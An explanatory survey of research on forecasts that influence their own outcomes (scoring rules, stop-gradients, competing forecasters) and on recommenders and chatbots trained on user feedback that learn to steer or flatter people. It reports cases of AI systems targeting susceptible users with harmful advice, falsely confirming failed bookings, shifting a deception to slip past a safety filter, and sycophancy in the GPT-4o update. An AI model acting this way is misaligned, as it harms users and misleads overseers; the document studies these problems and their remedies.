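Both rules rely on q staying the same whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper. Most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption.

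### A forecast that helps a bank fail

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance p that a bank will fail, and depositors react so that the true chance becomes 0.4 + 0.4p.

| Reported chance | True chance | Cost of misreporting | Remaining uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
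| 80% | 72% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The only honest report is the fixed point of 66.7%, but the forecaster scores best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail. By exaggerating, she loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.062 from lower uncertainty, because a bank with an 80% chance of failing is easier to predict than one with a 66.7% chance. She also steers the outcome, as in the example of the biased coin, by making the bank 13 percentage points more likely to fail than it would be after an honest forecast.

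For the quadratic rule, a short calculation gives the size of the misreport. Let f(p) be the true chance after report p, and let s be the slope of f, meaning how much the true chance rises per unit of reported chance. Unless the best report is stuck at one end of the scale, it satisfies

p − f(p) = s(p − 1/2).

The best report is therefore honest only if s is zero or the report is exactly 50%. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, the forecaster moves her report away from 50%. If it is self-defeating, s is negative and she moves her report towards 50%.

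### Honest reports almost never score best

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing the scoring rule does not, in general, remove the incentive to misreport. The work was partly motivated by "oracle AI", a proposal to make advanced AI systems safer by having them only answer questions, but the results also apply to human experts.

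For any strictly proper rule (one that penalises every misreport when the report doesn't affect the outcome) and any fixed point short of certainty, there is provably some response for which a different report scores better. This can happen even when the response is weak enough that there is only one fixed point.

The proof starts from a world in which every report comes true. Some accurate reports then score better than others. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an accurate 90% gets a smaller penalty than an accurate 60%. The proof then weakens the response very slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point still comes true exactly. The scores barely change, so a report that scored better than the fixed point before still does.

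Such cases are also typical. If the response is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point short of certainty is zero. This theorem holds for every sufficiently smooth strictly proper scoring rule, but it does not establish the size of the misreport.

### How large the misreport can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on the misreport. The limit grows with the forecaster's influence and shrinks as the rule penalises small errors more sharply. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the reported and true chances differ by at most half the slope. When the slope is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most that limit divided by one minus the slope. In the bank example, these limits are 20 and 33 percentage points, and the forecaster's best report reaches both.

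The logarithmic rule keeps the gap smaller, at most about 0.22 times the slope, or 9 percentage points for the bank. The forecaster's best report is 82%, which leaves the bank with a 73% chance of failing. Under this rule, a forecaster should never report 100% unless failure is certain, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

The researchers also ran simulations with the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a straight-line response, the largest misreports matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5, and reached 25 percentage points at 0.5. At higher slopes they shrank, because outcomes followed the reports more closely and no report can exceed 100%.

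They then generated 1,000 random responses with five possible outcomes, and the calculation finished in time for 948 of them. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the gap produced by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In the middle half of cases, the distance was between 0.042 and 0.138. The reports were further from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

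These forecasters had a lot of influence. The researchers' figures imply that changing the report could typically move the true probabilities by up to about 0.56 times the size of the change. Most forecasters have less influence than that and would gain less by misreporting. The fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes predicted the size of the misreport better than the forecaster's influence did.

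### A rule with very uneven stakes

If there are only two outcomes and the client knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, the client can choose a scoring rule that makes the misreport as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported chance. In the bank example, if the client tunes this rule to keep the misreport within one percentage point, the forecaster reports 68.3% and the true chance is 67.3%.

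The drawback is that this tuning penalises a small error almost 800 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. The researchers prove that every rule with such a tight limit has a similar problem, which gets exponentially worse as the limit tightens. They warn that an AI model trained this way might predict much less well in the range where penalties are small.

With three or more outcomes, uneven stakes cannot always make the misreport arbitrarily small. For any proper rule the client chooses, some responses lead to a misreport of at least a certain size. When the forecast's influence is small, this minimum is roughly proportional to that influence.

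### Training that takes the outcome as given

These results all concern a forecaster who chooses her report for its whole effect on her score. Many training methods ignore part of that effect. If the bank forecaster raises her report slightly above 66.7%, her score improves only because the bank becomes more likely to fail. A training method that treats the chance of failure as constant leaves out this gain, so it would keep the report at 66.7%.

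Programmers can enforce this with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating how to adjust the model. Repeated small adjustments then move the bank model to the honest 66.7%, even if it starts at 100%, just as they moved the loan model to its stable prediction.

In a post that preceded the 2023 paper, Treutlein and Hudson explain that ordinary training already works this way. The model makes a report, and the event happens or doesn't. The training method then calculates how a different report would have changed the penalty for that outcome, leaving out the report's effect on the outcome itself. The expected adjustment is therefore zero only at a fixed point, just as retraining leaves only a stable model unchanged.

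Other training methods use the same scores but include the forecast's influence on the outcome. For example, a reinforcement-learning method might try many reports and make the ones that scored well more likely. In the bank example, a forecaster trained this way would learn to report 100%. Whether training produces honest forecasts therefore depends on both the scoring rule and how the method uses the scores.

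Dividing influence among many forecasters has a similar effect to a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market in which the price is a weighted average of the traders' reports. If the price affects the bank the way the single forecast did, a trader with 1% of the weight gains nothing by misreporting by more than 0.2 percentage points.

A large trader can still distort the price. Suppose traders are predicting whether a bank will fail, and one trader has half the weight while many small traders share the rest. The large trader reports a 72.7% chance of failure, the small traders report 68.2% and the price is 70.5%. The true chance is 68.2%, so the small traders are more accurate than the market.

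### Which fixed point training reaches

There may be several honest reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance p of a bank run, and the true chance becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. A model trained in small steps with the outcome taken as given will approach 10% if it starts below 60%, and 90% if it starts above. It reaches 60% only if it starts there, as in the earlier bank-run example.

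A forecaster who maximises her expected quadratic score would instead report 100%. Her expected penalty is 0.09 if she honestly reports 10% or 90%, but only 0.054 if she reports 100%, because that report makes a run 94.6% likely. She would therefore make a run almost certain even though a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate.

Training with a stop-gradient might also end at 90%, but it would do so because of where it started, not because a run is easy to predict. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a forecaster safer for this reason, and because people can rely on its reports. They add that it would be safer still if there were only one fixed point and its consequences were acceptable. Developers who know the response could also choose the starting point, although they rarely know it well.

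### Forecasts that depend on the response

Another approach is to ask for a forecast of what would happen under each possible action. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which a forecast of many Covid cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In their simple version, the government acts whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works, so no single forecast can be right. But a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is right whatever the government does.

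This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is certain to exist only if its conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

A forecaster may still gain by lying about such a pair. Suppose half of a hospital's patients would survive with treatment A and a quarter with treatment B, and the hospital uses whichever treatment has the higher forecast survival rate. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses A and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the hospital uses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives A. Boeken and colleagues adapt these numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

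In this case, the forecast for the treatment that the hospital uses is at least honest. Boeken and colleagues prove that even the forecast for the chosen action can be dishonest if the client may respond to forecasts in any way. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another 90% of the time, but the client takes the better action only if the forecaster gives it exactly an 80% chance. The false forecast of 80% has an expected squared error of 0.10, while honest forecasts lead the client to take the other action, for which the expected squared error is 0.25.

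An impossibility theorem shows that for every scoring rule in a broad class, which includes the quadratic rule, a client could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast score better than an honest one. Few real clients would respond so strangely, but a client who wants a guarantee of honesty has to restrict how the forecasts will be used or change how the forecaster is rewarded.

### Paying for results or for repeated accuracy

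Boeken and colleagues offer a solution for each case. If the client always takes the action with the highest expected benefit according to the forecasts, it can pay the forecaster in proportion to the benefit that results. A forecaster who earns one point for each survivor expects 0.5 points per patient if the hospital uses A and 0.25 if it uses B, so she has no reason to steer the hospital to B.

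She could still report 90% for A, since the hospital would use A anyway. The researchers therefore add a small bonus for accuracy about the chosen action. The maximum bonus must be smaller than the difference in benefit between any two actions, so that a larger bonus never makes up for a worse action. With a maximum bonus of 0.2 points, she earns 0.65 points by reporting honestly, 0.62 by reporting 90% for A and 0.41 by steering the hospital to B.

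The other solution is to penalise the forecaster only for misreporting, by (p − q)², and not for the event's uncertainty. In the bank example, a report of 100% would then receive a penalty of 0.04, and the honest report would receive none. The client doesn't know q, but can estimate the penalty if the same forecast applies to at least two independent events.

Suppose the forecaster publishes one chance p for two similar banks. She pays (1 − p)² if both fail and p² if neither does, and she receives p(1 − p) if exactly one fails. If each bank fails with chance q, independently of the other, her expected payment is

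q²(1 − p)² + (1 − q)²p² − 2q(1 − q)p(1 − p) = (p − q)².

This method does not work for a one-off event, such as the failure of a single large bank. It also makes all fixed points equally attractive, so the forecaster in the bank-run example would no longer prefer a run, but would have no reason to prefer calm either. In the hospital example, the forecaster could still report 20% for A and 25% for B, and this would lower her score only if the hospital sometimes used A despite the forecast.

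Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that if the conditions block every route from forecast to outcome, a single refit gives the correct forecasts, and later refits leave them unchanged. This requires a flexible enough model, enough data and some chance of every action under every forecast. The researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to show that the conditions block every route.

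### Forecasters who compete

Many clients can say which outcome they prefer but cannot put a number on its benefit, and few would agree to take a bad action at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a remedy for such clients that uses at least two forecasters.

In Hudson's main example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, just low enough that these patients don't get the care. Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. If the forecaster reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care and her expected penalty is 0.09. If she reports honestly, the patients get the care and her expected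 penalty is 0.16.

Under Hudson's mechanism, each forecaster reports the chance of death with and without extra care. The unit considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Each forecaster's score is her accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero.

Suppose both forecasters give the false reports of 90% and 95%. The unit withholds the extra care, and both forecasters are equally accurate, so both score zero. But if one switches to the honest reports of 90% and 20%, the unit sees a favourable forecast for extra care and provides it. Her penalty is then 0.16 and her rival's is 0.72, so she gains 0.56 points by being honest.

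A forecaster no longer gains by steering towards an outcome that is easy to predict, because this improves her rival's accuracy as well. Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reports, the client takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, but a large error in one is risky because a rival could gain by persuading the client to take that action.

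The client can also compare many actions quickly by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and asking about each group. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

A second theorem covers scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. Such a rule gives this guarantee, whatever the client prefers, only if each forecaster's score is her own accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, plus a term that depends only on the others' reports. The theorem doesn't apply to paying for survivors, because that rule treats survival and death differently. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

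### Tests of competition and its main assumption

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. The training deliberately let the models learn from their influence on the client's choice.

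Models trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the client chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply. The client's results also stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scores became more accurate on both measures, and the client's results kept improving for longer.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the client. Making two slightly different forecasts compete removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the influence. These results show that the mechanism can work when there is a built-in incentive to steer, but the environment was artificial and the competing forecasts came from the same model.

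The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, a well-informed forecaster may gain by steering the client towards an action that her rival misjudges. Suppose action X succeeds 50% of the time and action Y 60%. One forecaster knows this, while her rival is right about Y but thinks X succeeds only 20% of the time. If both report what they believe, the client takes Y and both score zero. If the informed forecaster instead reports 61% for X, the client takes X, and she gains about 0.08 points because her rival's forecast is even less accurate than hers.

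Hudson lists weakening this assumption as future work and considers it less of a concern when one model produces all the forecasts. Competing companies with different data would be much further from satisfying the assumption.

### Models that do not plan for their score

One objection is that this argument applies only to a forecaster who understands her influence and uses it, and ordinary trained models do neither. A model that predicts bank failures from old records does not choose its predictions in order to cause failures and improve its score. The analysis of stop-gradients supports this objection, since standard training on recorded outcomes pushes a model towards fixed points rather than the best-scoring report.

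The objection doesn't apply to human experts, who can work out the bank example for themselves. Hudson describes several ways AI models could come to behave the same way without anyone intending it. A model might choose among possible predictions by estimating how each would score. It might be trained only on historical data and then behave differently once its predictions can affect events. Developers might also use training methods that don't rely on gradients.

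Selection between models can also lead to manipulation, without any model planning it. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of developers who compare several learning methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss. If the predictions affected the outcomes during the comparison, this favours methods that exploit that influence, even if each method uses a stop-gradient internally.

The strength of this pressure depends on the amount of data. Suppose a company tests two models on events that respond to forecasts as the bank in the example does. One always reports the honest 66.7% and the other always reports 100%. The second model's average penalty is 0.022 lower, but individual penalties vary so much that the company would need about 1,500 forecasts from each model to detect the difference reliably. A company that forecasts bank failures may never collect that many, but a platform that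 makes a million predictions a day would have them within minutes.

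## How training on people's reactions produces manipulation

A company that keeps whichever forecaster scores best may keep one that steers outcomes, even if no forecaster planned to. Similarly, training a recommendation system or a chatbot on people's clicks and ratings can produce one that steers people's beliefs and tastes.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. It has intent if it reasons about or plans how its behaviour will serve an objective. Influence is covert to the extent that the person does not know how the system is trying to change her, which distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion. An action harms her if she would have been better off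 without it.

Intent and harm are the hardest to establish. Researchers do not agree on how to detect intent in a model, but a definition of manipulation that ignores intent would include accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system tried once at random. Harm depends on which changes in a person are bad. Changing beliefs is not always bad, since a maths tutor is supposed to change what pupils believe.

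A workable definition of manipulation by a trained model is a regular pattern of influence that training rewards, that people are largely unaware of, and that leaves them worse off. This definition does not require the model to plan anything, and training can produce such a pattern simply by reinforcing behaviour that happened to score well.

### What different kinds of training reward

Suppose a video app can show a user cookery videos or conspiracy videos. She clicks on cookery videos 50% of the time. At first she clicks on conspiracy videos 40% of the time, but each one the app shows her raises that figure by 10 percentage points, up to 80%.

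| Videos shown | Expected clicks if all are cookery | Expected clicks if all are conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

A model fitted once to records of new users predicts 50% for cookery and 40% for conspiracy, so the app shows her cookery. This training cannot reward influence, because the records were complete before the model made any recommendations. The model can still copy manipulation already in the data. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative ways of writing from it.

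If the company retrains the model on each new round of clicks, every refit treats the user's current tastes as fixed. While she sees only cookery videos, the click data keep favouring cookery. But if an early model showed her two conspiracy videos, she would click on the next one 60% of the time, and a model refitted to her latest behaviour would switch to showing conspiracy videos. Retraining would respond to the change in her tastes and then reinforce it, even though it did not reward the change.

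Reinforcement learning can reward the change itself, because it can score a series of actions by their total reward. If the reward is the number of clicks over ten videos, the model learns to show conspiracy videos from the start, giving up a tenth of a click on the first video to gain two clicks overall. If the reward counted clicks over fewer than three videos, cookery videos would still earn more.

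Selecting among models creates the same pressure as selecting among forecasters. If the company trained several versions of its model to predict the next click and kept the one that got the most clicks over ten videos, a version that happened to show conspiracy videos would win by seven clicks to five. Carroll and colleagues warn that this outer loop of retraining, tuning and selection could favour long-term manipulation even when each model optimises only a short-term measure.

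### An early test of the outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop has this effect. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, however long it trains. They were concerned that changing the training method could lead a learner to act on a hidden incentive, even if the performance measure stayed the same.

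They built very simple environments in which any learner that could find the incentive would probably act on it. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average 0, so the intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended solution has an average squared error of 2 per round, adding the errors for the two numbers. Always predicting 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second cuts this to about 1.25.

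Ordinary gradient training almost never produced this trick, because the adjustment after each round depends only on that round's error, and raising the second prediction increases that error.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly alters the learning rates. With large populations, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that predict above 0.5 by chance, and population-based training then copies them because their errors are lower. More frequent copying also made predictions above 0.5 more common.

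In another test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round. The learners' objective was to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should always have defected. They did so under ordinary training, but often cooperated under population-based training, even when its outer loop compared them after every round.

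Such a short comparison cannot measure the later benefit of cooperating. The researchers explain that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher score. This is confounding, because the higher score comes from the earlier move. The same confounding affected Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, without any outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

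As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place, so the first learner gains no advantage when the learners are compared. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, but ten learners compared after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

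Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. In this simulation, seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and users who are shown articles they like return more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and replaced the original mix of users faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left.

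The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strongly real readers react. It does show that an outer loop can increase the shift. Recommenders from population-based training shifted users more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that the less accurate recommenders could not exploit their influence.

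### Recommenders that change what people like

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer. Some tastes make users' choices more predictable, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole series of recommendations.

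The researchers scored the chosen items by users' current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They treated the last as an estimate of how people would change without the recommender's influence.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
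| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but users gained nothing from what it showed them, judged by the tastes they started with. It had shifted almost everyone towards the same small range of tastes. The short-term recommender shifted people in the same direction, but not as far.

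The penalised recommender was also rewarded for recommending items that users would have liked with their original tastes or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. It got 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender but did much better on the other two measures. Some improvement was to be expected, because it was trained on the measures used to judge it. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting is like this.

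Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. The 2023 review by Carroll and colleagues cites studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. These studies show that recommenders can influence people, but not that training led them to exploit this. The review also notes that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, as one would expect if their systems had learned that such posts attract clicks. But these posts could also spread because friends share them or publishers produce more of them. Outside researchers can rarely settle the question because platforms keep their models secret, and a company that found manipulation in its own system would have little reason to publish the result.

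### Language models that learn whom to mislead

Chatbot companies can train their models on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it towards the highly rated conversations and away from the poorly rated ones. The next round started with the newly trained model.

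The conversations covered four situations in which the researchers expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

- Some users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- Some asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they could not see.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they tried it and enjoyed it.
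- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views and gave high ratings to replies that agreed with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The model encouraged the urges, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

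At first, all the simulated users rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small fraction reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The chatbot could distinguish the two groups by their background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave good advice to nearly everyone else. It also did this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

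Training favours targeting because it increases approval. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that treats everyone the same gets approval from at most 98% of users, while one that tells the two groups apart can get it from all of them. The gain is only two percentage points, but it comes entirely from the people whom the replies harm.

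This makes the harm difficult to find by testing a model on typical users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should hear something else. Even models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not change.

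The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's test scores, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

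When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. Some of the reasoning described influencing the user for her own good. This reasoning suggests intent, but it is much weaker evidence than the pattern of targeting, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it produces its answers.

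The main limitation is that language models played all the users. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it from real people, and they call the feedback in the smoking example unrealistic. Testing on real users would be ethically problematic because it would mean giving vulnerable people harmful advice. The researchers point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human approval became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general concern but not the finding about targeting, because its models knew nothing about the individuals rating them.

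### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

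OpenAI's checks before release worked much like an outer loop. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and its results on the standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

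This is the clearest case of user approval helping a worse model reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and may block a release because of a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

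### Sycophancy and its effects on people

Sycophancy extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from the GPT-4o generation and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

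In one of the researchers' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Afterwards, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, so it cannot show what happened to their relationships.

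More recent results are mixed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and asked 200 people to discuss policy questions with it. They separately measured how accurate each version remained when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
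| None | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% |

Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the very sycophantic version significantly higher than the model without special instructions. If this holds more widely, developers who rely on user ratings would be discouraged from making models more critical but would have little reason to add further flattery. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences that a company with millions of ratings can train on.

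The version people talked to had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions, but several studies found effects on confidence. Naveed and Fain found that people were more likely to become less confident after talking to the accurate version than after talking to the ordinary one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *SWAY* (2026) reports that Batista and Griffiths also found that users became more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

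### Poor feedback or steering

A simpler explanation than steering for much of this evidence is that people sometimes approve of bad answers, and training produces more of the answers they approve of. This can happen without any change in people's tastes or beliefs.

Even that explanation may blame human raters too much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements that developers can use to train chatbots. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the other did. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

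| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is deserved because the user was right. But voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, subjects close to the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims could learn to agree with invalid ones too.

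They also found sources of sycophancy that do not involve human ratings. Training a model on another language model's grades for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, compared with training on grades that gave those qualities less weight. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before her question raised the rate by seven points. The models received no further training, so they could not have learned this by influencing that user.

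Poor feedback and steering can produce the same behaviour but differ in where the reward comes from. With poor feedback, a flattering answer scores well because the person already likes flattery, whereas with steering, an answer scores well because it changes the person, who then gives better ratings or more clicks later. Williams and colleagues' experiments include both. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so training could not reward any later change in the user. In the smoking example, the advice changed what the user did, which changed her later ratings. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this is weak evidence against steering.

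The strongest evidence of steering would be behaviour that lowers a model's score now and raises it later. A prediction above 0.5 does this in Krueger and colleagues' number-guessing test, as does the first conspiracy video in the invented app. Flattery usually scores well immediately, so when a chatbot flatters, we cannot tell from that alone which process produced the behaviour.

A developer could test the two explanations by training two copies of a chatbot on ratings from long conversations. For one copy, the same user would rate every reply. For the other, a similar person who had not seen the earlier replies would rate each later one, so the chatbot could not benefit from changing its user. If both copies became equally sycophantic, poor feedback would be the more likely cause. If the first became more sycophantic than the second, or sacrificed early ratings for later ones, that would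 be evidence of steering. The developer could also ask people who had used each copy for a month to rate the same answers, to see whether their standards had changed.

The two problems need different remedies. Better-informed raters would help with poor feedback, because they would notice a false booking confirmation or a bad argument. They might not prevent steering, because a person whose tastes have changed may rate an answer accurately by her new tastes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

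## Language models trained on text that models wrote

Besides user ratings, a chatbot's replies can affect later models through text on the web. People publish the replies in articles, reviews and forum posts, and developers collect web text to train new models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention an early case at Google, where researchers worried that their translation system would learn from its own translations published online. They began to watermark its output, adding a hidden signal that let them recognise it later.

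Developers also train on model output deliberately. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), research organisations now spend heavily on having models rewrite web pages as training text. In both cases, using a language model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), changes the text that later models learn to predict.

### How quickly human text corrects a model

Hardt treats human writing as the stable signal in this loop. In each round, a share λ of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new human text. Let P* be the probabilities with which people choose the next token in some context, and P(t) the model's probabilities. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model learns the mixture exactly, so

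P(t+1) − P* = λ(P(t) − P*).

Suppose people follow a certain phrase with the word "however" 10% of the time, but the first model gives it a 30% chance. With λ = 0.9, the next model gives it a 28% chance. After ten rounds, about 35% of the error remains (0.9¹⁰), and the model gives the word a 17% chance. So a small share of human text is enough to correct the model eventually.

That share can even shrink over time, as long as the shares from all the rounds add up to infinity. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, the shares add up to only 20%, so retraining never removes more than about a fifth of the error.

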